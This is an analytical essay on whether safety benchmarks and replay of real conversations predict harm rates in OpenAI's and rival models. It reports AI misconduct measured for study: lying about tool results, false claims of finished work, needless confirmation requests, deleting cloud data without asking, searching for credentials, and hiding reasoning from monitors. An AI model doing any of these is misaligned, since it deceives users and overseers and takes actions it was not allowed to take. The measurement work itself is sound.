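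The good result for GPT-5.4 also depends on which system card supplies the scores. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave new figures for older models. The reported unsafe share for GPT-5.2 went from 2.1% to 7.3% for hate and from 0.9% to 5.2% for sexual content involving minors, while GPT-5.4's figures stayed the same. On the new figures, both categories seem to improve from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, although both harm rates rose. If we use the scores from this April card wherever they exist, the benchmark correctly predicts the direction of 14 of 27 changes, including 5 of the 13 large ones. The April card has no scores for GPT-5, so the first model change keeps its original figures.

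Some of the revisions are very large. At GPT-5.1's release, OpenAI reported an unsafe share of 14.0% for non-violent wrongdoing. The figure for the same model was 16.3% in the March 2026 card and 1.0% in the April card. OpenAI's general explanation is that the comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models and that results vary a little between runs. But a sixteenfold drop in seven weeks looks more like a change in the prompts or the judge.

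Two other kinds of harm, which Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, show the same pattern. They are emotional reliance (encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot) and mental health (reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs). OpenAI tests both with long conversations in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the share of acceptable replies rose from 95.3% to 98.5% for emotional reliance and from 97.5% to 98.5% for mental health. But Williams and colleagues found that harm rates in ChatGPT traffic also rose, from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 for emotional reliance and from 3.5 to 5.2 for mental health. Most real chats are neither long nor adversarial, so GPT-5.4 may well do better than GPT-5.2 when users try to provoke it and worse in ordinary use.

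### The same score can mean very different rates

The scores are no better as a direct guide to how common each harm is. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the violence prompts and 6.7% of the sexual-content prompts. In production traffic, sexual-content violations were more common, at 110.2 per 100,000 answers compared with 13.7 for violence. Each percentage point on the benchmark corresponded to about 0.8 violations per 100,000 answers for violence and 16 for sexual content, a twentyfold difference. Applying the violence ratio to sexual content would have forecast about 5 violations per 100,000 answers instead of the actual 110.2.

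The scores are of some use for ordering the categories by harm rate. Spearman's rank correlation between the nine scores and the nine harm rates is 0.78 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.50 for GPT-5, 0.58 for GPT-5.1 and 0.40 for GPT-5.2. With nine categories, a correlation must reach about 0.6 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so only the GPT-5.4 correlation is clearly better than chance.

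The ratio also varies within a category. For hate, one percentage point of the hard-prompt score corresponded to about 1 violation per 100,000 with GPT-5 and more than 8 with GPT-5.2. The score fell by a factor of 7.6 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the harm rate roughly halved.

### Fitting a line to earlier releases

Williams and colleagues gave the benchmark a better chance by converting each score into a rate, using the history of that category alone. For a category *c*, let *x* be the unsafe share on Challenging Prompts and *q* the harm rate in traffic. They assume that

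log *q* = α log *x* + β

and choose α and β to minimise the squared errors across GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then put GPT-5.4's score into the equation and undo the logarithm. Each category gets its own α and β, so the twentyfold difference between violence and sexual content does no damage.

Because the equation uses logarithms, doubling the score always multiplies the forecast by the same amount, 2^α. If α is 1, the forecast doubles too. If α is 0, the score has no effect and the forecast is the geometric average of past rates.

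Harassment shows how it works. The three earlier models had unsafe shares of 24.1%, 29.4% and 19.0%, and harm rates of 32.0, 70.4 and 56.0 per 100,000. The best line through the logarithms of these numbers has a slope of about 0.43, which gives

forecast ≈ 12.8 × (unsafe share in %)^0.43

GPT-5.4's unsafe share was 21.0%, so the forecast is about 48 per 100,000. The actual rate was 63.4, a multiplicative error of 1.3.

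| Category | GPT-5.4's unsafe share | Forecast from the score | Actual harm rate | GPT-5.2's harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 39.0 | 17.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 24.9 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 12.3 | 7.2 |
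| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

Rates are per 100,000 answers. Seven of the nine forecasts are within about a factor of two of the actual rate, which is respectable for harms this rare. The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing is off by a factor of 16, and the forecast for extremism by more than 30.

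Both failures come from a score of zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Williams and colleagues add half a case, as they do for harm rates. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast of 0.7 is consistent with a set of about 300 prompts, where zero unsafe responses would count as roughly 0.17%. The lowest score used to fit the line was 7.7%, so the forecast is a long extrapolation. It also depends on the number of prompts. With 3,000 prompts, zero unsafe responses would count as about 0.017%, and the forecast would fall to about 0.1, even further from the actual 11.4.

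Extremism is worse because the three earlier models also scored zero. After the half-case adjustment, their scores can differ only if OpenAI graded a different number of prompts for each model, so any slope in the line reflects the number of prompts, not the models' behavior. The geometric average of the three past rates, which ignores the scores, would have given about 0.6, still far below the actual 4.6 but closer than the line's 0.1.

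It's less clear that the benchmark contributed much to the seven good forecasts. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same harm rate as GPT-5.2 gives a more accurate forecast than the score in five of the nine categories, and a slightly less accurate one in the other four. The median error under that assumption is a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.9 for the score. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the past harm rates, which the line also uses.

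Refitting the lines from the published figures supports this reading. The slopes are about 0.16 for hate and 0.14 for self-harm, so the score has little effect on either forecast. The slope is about −1 for sexual content and about −0.6 for violent wrongdoing, so in these two categories a worse score leads to a lower forecast. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on the sexual-content prompts and its harm rate did rise, but the fitted line forecast a large fall, from 88.7 to 53.9.

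The forecast comes out this way because each line has two adjustable numbers and only three points to fit, so a single odd release can tilt it either way. From three points, we can't tell whether a few more releases would bring the slopes closer to something sensible or show that the score and the harm rate have no stable relationship in some categories.

The harm rates they are fitted to also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation comes from updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and some from changes in what users ask. The benchmark's prompts are fixed, so its scores don't reflect changes in users' requests, and it may have missed some changes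 in harm rates for reasons unrelated to the quality of its prompts.

The study's results call for some caution because OpenAI employees ran it on OpenAI's models, used an OpenAI model as the judge, and compared Challenging Prompts with their own method, replay. They had registered the fitting equation in advance, but after seeing the GPT-5.4 rates they found a mistake in how they had computed the benchmark forecasts. Correcting it improved those forecasts and weakened the evidence for replay, raising the *p*-value for the comparison from 0.006 to 0.047. They say the corrected result should not count as confirmation. It is reassuring that the correction went against their own method, but the benchmark forecasts in the table are still not blind predictions.

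### Prompts chosen because a model failed on them

Challenging Prompts has another problem, which more data wouldn't fix. It uses conversations selected because earlier models had behaved badly in them. Cases selected for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 logged prompts. On 9,900 of them, a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it runs, and on the other 100 it has a 50% chance. Running every prompt once will produce about 99 failures from the large group and 50 from the small one. If the developer makes a test from these 149 failed prompts and runs the model on them again, it will fail on only about 26, or 17%, because most of the original failures came from prompts with a 1% failure rate.

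Suppose a second model is exactly as harmful on the full 10,000 prompts, but its 100 weak spots are scattered at random among them. It will fail on about 1.5% of the test, so it looks more than ten times safer than the first model even though their harm rates are identical. Real models from the same developer share many weaknesses, so the effect would be smaller, but in the same direction. Models whose failures supplied the prompts look worse than they are compared with later models.

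OpenAI gives a similar explanation for one of its other tests. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it reports how models responded to jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected given how the prompts were made. It credits Astra's high refusal rate to better training. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

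It is hard to say how much this distorts the scores of the four GPT-5 releases. OpenAI introduced Challenging Prompts with ChatGPT agent, before GPT-5, so all four releases came after the original selection. But the system cards describe the source of the prompts only as "our existing models", and later additions may include failures from the GPT-5 series. Regression to the mean can't explain every change in the scores, since GPT-5.1 scored worse than GPT-5 in eight categories. It could help explain why, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the unsafe share for sexual content involving minors fell almost tenfold while the harm rate fell only from 9.4 to 7.2. Training on similar prompts would produce the same pattern.

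### Later system cards

OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.4, but it has not yet published the figures needed to add any of them to the fitted lines. The GPT-5.5 card gives new scores and a replay forecast, both from before the release. When GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, OpenAI had production data for GPT-5.5 but said that its measurement pipeline had changed too much to check the earlier estimates fairly. It had also merged harassment into hate, which breaks the series for two of the nine categories. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because policies, judges and prompts change.

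The new scores would also be hard to use for prediction. GPT-5.5's unsafe share for extremism was 7.5%, after three models with no failures, so a line fitted to the earlier results gives no basis for predicting a production rate from that score. Its unsafe share for hate was 13.2%, but OpenAI found that the failures came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. A fitted line would have predicted more hate speech because of that grading error.

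The benchmark and replay gave different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its unsafe share on the sexual-content prompts was 5.2%, almost unchanged from 5.6% for GPT-5.5, while replay forecast a 40% rise in violations, from about 50 to 70 per 100,000. For gore, the unsafe share rose from 20.0% to 29.2%, but replay showed no significant change. Measured harm rates for GPT-5.6 Sol in these two categories would show which method was right. The contents list of OpenAI's August 2026 update has an entry for Challenging Prompts but none for production forecasts, and the September card for GPT-6 Astra presents its Challenging Prompts scores without measured rates from traffic.

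## Replaying real conversations through a new model

In a replay test, a developer uses real conversations with its current model instead of curated prompts. It has the unreleased model write the next answer in each conversation, then measures the share of new answers that a judge model flags. The requests roughly match the mix that users send, so the developer can use the flagged share directly as a forecast of the harm rate, without fitting a line to convert benchmark scores into harm rates.

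### How replay works

Williams and colleagues sample user messages at random from all eligible traffic and have a new model answer them. For example, if they sample the third of five messages that someone sent GPT-5.2 in a January 2026 chat, they delete everything after that message and have GPT-5.4 write the answer. GPT-5.4 therefore continues a conversation whose first two answers came from GPT-5.2. Sampling messages weights each chat by its number of user messages, as a harm rate requires. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI instead describes sampling whole conversations and replacing the last answer, which gives every chat the same weight regardless of length.

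An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and the team adds a category for any it finds. The team freezes the judge's instructions for every category and uses the share of replayed answers that the judge flags in each category as the forecast. If the company releases the model, the same judge grades a sample of real traffic with the same instructions. The team then checks whether its categories missed an important new fault, whether each known fault became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the observed ones.

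If the judge's instructions stay fixed, a wrong forecast can't be blamed on a change of judge. But a close match between the forecast and the measured rate shows only that replay predicts the judge's verdicts, not that the verdicts are right. The judge's false alarms inflate both rates, so the two may agree well even if the true harm rate is quite different.

For GPT-5.4, the list had 20 categories. Eleven cover forbidden content: the nine in Challenging Prompts, plus emotional reliance and mental health. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results ("lying about tools"), stating as fact something the model treated as untrue in its reasoning ("fabricated facts"), and asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task ("confirmation hacking").

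The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts in early March 2026, before the model's launch. It then improved the pipeline and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the launch but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Replay's advantage over the line fitted to Challenging Prompts was not statistically significant with the March forecasts (*p* = 0.13), but it was with the April forecasts, even after the later correction that strengthened the benchmark's forecasts. The team ran replay for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only in retrospect.

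### Which faults became more common

Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 comparisons, and Challenging Prompts did so in 16 of the same 27. Random guessing would get at least 20 right about 1% of the time.

Replay's whole advantage over the benchmark comes from the 13 changes of at least a factor of 1.5, where replay got 12 right and the benchmark got 7. Random guessing would get 12 or more right about 0.2% of the time, though the true chance is higher because some categories rise and fall together. On the 14 smaller changes, replay got 8 right and the benchmark got 9, both close to chance. Across all 20 categories, including the dishonest behaviours that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, replay got 84% of the large changes right.

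The one large forecasting error was for sexual content in GPT-5.2. The replay forecast was a fall from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 answers, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

These predictions compare one replayed rate with another, so any pipeline bias that affects both models equally cancels out. For hate, replay gave rates of 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 17.8 and 39.0. Both forecasts were too low, but they correctly showed an increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

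### How common they became

Across 60 pairs of category and model (20 categories for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the forecast and measured rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is weaker evidence for replay than it seems, because some faults are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the judge flagged 322 answers per 100,000 for fabricated facts and only 2 for reasoning that mentions being under evaluation. Any forecast that gives common faults high rates and rare ones low rates will correlate strongly with the observed rates. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for replay and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

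In their primary test, Williams and colleagues compared replay with that second forecast, which assumes that nothing changes. The results did not support their registered hypothesis that replay would beat it (*p* = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst cases.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
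| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Reasoning that mentions being under evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Rates are per 100,000 answers. In the first three rows, replay forecast a large change that did happen, which a forecast of no change can't do. In the last two, it forecast a large fall, but the rate rose. Calculator hacking was 21 times more common than forecast. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the pipeline in its current form.

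The test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is *p* and the judge flags *K* of *N* answers, the loss is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and the lower loss wins. A common fault contributes more flagged answers, so errors on common faults weigh more. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, yet it cost replay more than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. In units of 0.0001, and relative to the guess of no change, fabricated facts added 10.0 to replay's loss, calculator hacking added 5.7, and lying about tools took off 9.7. The other 17 categories almost cancelled out, adding about 0.5. The result therefore turns on three categories. Without fabricated facts, the total would favour replay, and without lying about tools it would favour the guess of no change by far more.

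A copying error made replay look better in an earlier version of the analysis. The team had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the guess of no change look much less accurate than it was. Correcting the figure raised the *p*-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

Williams and colleagues argue that replay does better in the categories that matter, those whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay came closer than the guess of no change in 8 of these 11 categories and in 3 of the other 9. But the guess of no change is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group, and nobody knows before a release which categories will be in it. Averaged over all 20 categories on a logarithmic scale, the errors are nearly the same, about 1.75 for replay and 1.80 for the guess of no change.

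GPT-5.4 also behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours using the old model's rate as the prediction. Replay might do better on a release that changed more, but one blind comparison isn't enough to tell. On this evidence, a developer could estimate a new model's rate about as well by looking up the last model's, but has good reason to run replay to find out what is about to get worse.

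### Where the errors come from

A replay forecast can go wrong because the replayed model runs under different conditions from the deployed one, or because the old conversations differ from the ones the new model will have. Williams and colleagues separated these effects by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 after its release. Write 5.4→5.2 for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, and 5.4→5.4 for the rate when it answers conversations from its own. Then

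forecast / actual = (5.4→5.2 / 5.4→5.4) × (5.4→5.4 / actual)

The last ratio compares the same model on the same traffic in replay and in ChatGPT, so it measures the mismatch between the two environments. The ratio before it compares the same model in the same replay setup on different conversations, so it reflects both changes in what users ask and the presence of another model's answers earlier in the chat.

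Because the ratios multiply, they can offset each other. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by 50%, the forecast is 0.75 of the actual rate. It is off by a factor of 1.33, which is smaller than the separate errors of 2 and 1.5.

Differences between the replay environment and ChatGPT caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replica of ChatGPT, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that replay generated its answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. This is fairly encouraging for the method because a developer can repair its own software but can't know in advance what users will ask. Replaying only the latest conversations may also reduce the mismatch between replayed conversations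 and new ones. The team had sampled from each model's whole period of use and later concluded that recent weeks might have worked better.

Some of the error is also due to chance. If replay finds *k*₁ cases of a fault and real traffic contains *k*₂, the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates has a standard error of about √(1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂). With ten cases in each sample, even a perfect replay would be off by a factor of more than 2.1 about a tenth of the time. With 100 cases in each, that factor is about 1.3. OpenAI used this calculation in the GPT-5.6 card, where it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 itself. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content, and most of those errors were small enough to be chance. The median was 1.5 for dishonesty and similar faults, and several of those errors were too large to be chance.

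### Replaying work that uses tools

Conversations in which the model uses tools are much harder to replay faithfully. A coding agent may read files, run commands and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of systems that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. To test realism, they showed a judge built on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge mistook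 the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from a judge that could not tell them apart.

The team had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so the 49.5% may not hold for a different judge. In the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards, which used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated run won only about 42% of the time. As a more direct check of the simulation, the team replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks through GPT-5.4 itself. OpenAI reports that the resulting rates of misbehaviour were just about within the error bars of the real rates.

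### Finding faults that nobody was tracking

Replay can also reveal faults that no benchmark tests for, because researchers can collect the model's answers before deciding what to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and no evaluation at the time covered it. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a replay of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found the behaviour before release. This is only one retrospective test, and the behaviour was fairly common.

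The audit of real traffic for GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team then worked out how rare a fault would have to be to escape the audit. They assumed that there are at most ten new kinds of fault, and that the audit catches any kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 answers. To keep the total risk of a miss at 5%, each kind may have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. A fault that occurs 20 times on average meets that condition, which gives a limit of 20 in 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. The same rule would give a limit of about 10 per 100,000 for a replay of 200,000 answers. The weak point is the assumption that the audit catches every fault that occurs at least ten times, because calculator hacking is the only evidence for it.

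### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay WildChat. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final answer in 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, then compared the results with the rates in ChatGPT. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replay with recent production data. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected from guessing (*p* = 0.0025), but it is weak evidence for choosing between two particular models.

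Sheahan and Carroll extended the experiment to five models by adding GPT-5 and the older o3. The rank correlation with production within each category averaged 0.57. For comparison, swapping two models that are two places apart in an otherwise matching ranking of five gives a correlation of 0.6.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were rough. About 95% fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so if the forecast was 10 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110. The correlation on the logarithmic scale was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for production data. WildChat's conversations are old, so it is perhaps surprising that they had any predictive value.

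The paper and the blog post give different figures for what looks like the same experiment. The average error for dishonesty and similar faults is 2.5 in the paper and 3.6 in the post. Sheahan and Carroll explain that they ran the analysis on additional models. Their list of 19 categories also differs slightly, as it includes biological risk but leaves out sexual content involving minors and reasoning about being under evaluation.

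Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for faults tied to tools and multi-step work. Sheahan and Carroll mark six categories as closest to such work: calculator hacking, lying about tools, fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, false claims of finished work, and false promises to keep working in the background. Multiplicative errors in these six were about 37 times larger than in the rest. A few very large misses must account for most of that difference, since 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. WildChat did bring out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in ChatGPT, so old chats can sometimes predict faults in tool use. Still, most of WildChat consists of short exchanges without tools, and an outsider can't tell which of the six forecasts is wildly wrong.

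Outsiders also can't see the model's raw reasoning, which the judge uses to decide, for example, whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average forecast error for these faults from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper, a difference that could be due to chance, and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most, with errors about three times larger.

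### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI now publishes replay forecasts in some of its system cards, but readers have had little chance to check them. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI estimated that 56 of every 100,000 answers from the model would break its harassment policy. It called the pipeline experimental and warned that it sometimes has significant biases, which were visible when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic. The forecast did not account for the filters around the model, so OpenAI expected the rate in ChatGPT to be lower.

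Three months later, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier forecast. Nearly all of this drop must come from changes in how OpenAI measures the rate, because OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 in the same card and found no significant change in harassment between the two models. Forecasts from different cards are therefore no more comparable than Challenging Prompts scores are. The useful number is the change between two models replayed through the same pipeline.

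On that basis, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. It found no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust that threshold for the number of categories. Even if nothing had changed, twenty such tests would give up to two false alarms on average, so the fact that both reductions passed does not make them equally reliable.

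The closest thing to a check on replay's predictions since GPT-5.4 comes from coding inside OpenAI. Replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw similar-sized increases when it monitored its employees' real use of the model, though the card does not show the two sets of rates side by side. Some of the replayed traffic came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the previous model's conversations.

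OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as seriously misaligned and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Despite the general improvement, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI presents these results as a signal about its internal use, because outside customers use the model differently.

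### What replay misses

Replay generates only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have replied or whether a slightly worse answer would have led to a much worse one later. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but those estimates are averages over all traffic, and most chats are short. Stopping after one answer may matter more for harms that build up slowly. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as replay had predicted, though the published analysis doesn't show whether longer simulations would have improved the forecast.

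Replay also misses new uses, because the conversations come from people who were using the old model and its tools. If a new model can operate a browser well or handle long legal documents, people will bring it requests that the old logs don't contain. The four GPT-5 releases were similar enough that this caused only moderate errors, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about larger jumps between models. Their forecast is based on consumer chats without attachments, so it also doesn't cover what happens when a company connects the model to its own systems through the API.

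The biggest limitation of replay is that it can miss rare failures. OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more risky conversations and reweighting the results to correct for this, but that helps only if the old logs contain conversations that would provoke the failure. For severe and very rare harms, they still recommend tests in which people try to make the model fail. A low forecast rate of weapons-related answers gives little information about what a determined attacker could get from the model.

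Dishonesty may also become harder to detect in newer models. For several of the dishonesty categories, the judge relies on the model's reasoning, where a plan to mislead is often explicit. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less revealing than earlier models', and that the model can shorten it when told that a monitor is reading. If a model stops writing down what it is doing, the forecast and the rate measured after release will both fall and still agree, even if the model is just as dishonest.

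## Comparing models from several developers: when the order holds and when it reverses

A developer can compare its new model with its old one by replaying its own logs. Customers and regulators more often want to compare models from rival companies. They have no logs, so they rely on benchmark scores. For that purpose, the scores only need to put the models in the right order.

### WildChat and Petri

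Sheahan and Carroll found that two rankings of rival models matched unusually closely. They collected answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers, including OpenAI, and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. Because companies permit different content, they did not give the judge OpenAI's list of forbidden categories. It marked whether each answer contained any behaviour it judged misaligned, and a model's score was the share of its answers that did.

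They compared this ranking with scores from Petri, an open-source auditing tool made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Anthropic, researchers write short instructions about a scenario to test, an "auditor" model uses them to hold a simulated conversation of several turns with the model under test, and judge models score the transcript. The scenarios target serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight.

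Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models came in the same order. If there were no ties, this means one model moved two places between the rankings and the others kept their order relative to each other. Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri scores from a published chart and had to infer some models' names from their release dates, but mistakes in doing so would more likely have weakened the match than created it.

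Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is correct. Everyday chats may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that persists under Petri's pressure. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, poor handling of uncertainty and refusing at the wrong times, even though its scenarios target rare and serious ones.

The sample size suggests ordinary faults largely determine at least the WildChat ranking. At GPT-5.4's rates in ChatGPT, all nine kinds of forbidden content together would turn up in about 27 of 10,000 answers, and hate in about four. Counts that small could hardly produce a stable ranking of 15 models. Both sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, so if newer models do better on nearly everything, two very different tests could rank the models similarly because both put them in order of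 age.

The judge, GPT-5.4, may also have found answers from OpenAI's models more acceptable because they share its policies and safety methods, even though it did not know which model had written each answer. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The match with Petri is more reassuring, because the Petri scores came from researchers at Anthropic. If GPT-5.4 had favoured OpenAI's models enough to reorder the list, the two rankings would probably have disagreed more.

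### Why the match doesn't validate Petri

The match doesn't show that Petri predicts production rates, because the WildChat ranking doesn't order models by production rate. Sheahan and Carroll could check WildChat against real traffic only for OpenAI's models, where the rank correlation within a category averaged 0.57.

Suppose that both correlations, *a* = 0.973 between Petri and WildChat and *b* = 0.57 between WildChat and production, described the same models and the same faults. The correlation between Petri and production would then have to lie within

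*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

or between about 0.36 and 0.74. But the two correlations describe different things. The check against ChatGPT covered five OpenAI models, a fixed list of faults and the company's full set of safeguards. The comparison with Petri covered models from several companies, reached through their APIs, and counted any fault the judge noticed. So the formula gives no limits here, and for the other developers' models the link between WildChat and production is an assumption.

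Audit scores are also poor estimates of frequency. Anthropic calls the frequency figures from its own audits, which search for failures, a rough ballpark. Its scenarios often contain details tailored to the models it was testing at the time, so a lower rate for another model may only mean that the search missed the version of a scenario that would have made that model fail. Like Challenging Prompts, such an audit can make the models used to build it look worse than others.

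### Child safety: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4

Rankings match less well in *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on its own child-safety benchmark and on an older one, Safe-Child-LLM.

| Model | Rank on Safe-Child-LLM | Rank on CAREBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 5 | 4 |

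The rank correlation is only 0.2. Four of the ten pairs change order, and three of those involve GPT-5.4.

Safe-Child-LLM has 200 prompts drawn from collections written with adults in mind, including HarmBench, and mainly tests whether a model refuses openly harmful requests. CAREBench has 500 prompts about earlier warning signs. In some, an adult asks for help that would make it easier to manipulate or trace a child, often under the cover of fiction, research or child protection. In others, a child is becoming dependent on the chatbot. An answer passes if the model recognises the risk and refuses, calms the situation or points to better help. GPT-5.4 failed 58.0% of the CAREBench prompts. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues conclude that it is good at refusing blunt requests but often misses risks specific to children.

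The grading may also have contributed. Three judge models score each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (severe), and the benchmark adds the scores using weights of 0.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An answer fails if the total is at least 1.7. If Opus gives a 2, which the grading instructions describe as benign but perhaps borderline, and the others give a 1, the total is exactly 1.7 and the answer fails. GPT-5.4 would have to give at least a 4 to fail an answer on its own. Opus's score therefore decided the result for most borderline answers, including its own, and Opus came first of the five models on CAREBench.

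The team chose the weights to match human labels as closely as possible, and the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55 between the panel and parents and 0.52 between parents). This makes strong favouritism less likely but doesn't rule out a mild preference for answers in Claude's style.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did not base CAREBench on usage data, and Safe-Child-LLM's prompts come from adversarial collections. CAREBench may give the more useful order if children's risky conversations with chatbots are mostly about loneliness and attachment, while Safe-Child-LLM may be more useful if children mostly ask blunt questions about dangerous things.

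### A fine-tuned Llama against its starting point

Two benchmarks can even give conflicting results on whether a model has become safer than its earlier version. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on school maths problems and measured its harmful answers before and after.

After maths training, the model gave harmful answers to a much smaller share of requests than the original model did on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. On BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful in intent, it gave harmful answers to a larger share than the original. Llama Guard 3 graded both sets, so a difference in judges can't explain the reversal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues present this as their clearest example, so such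 reversals are probably less common than it suggests. Still, a company that ran only SORRY-Bench would have concluded that the maths training had made its model safer.

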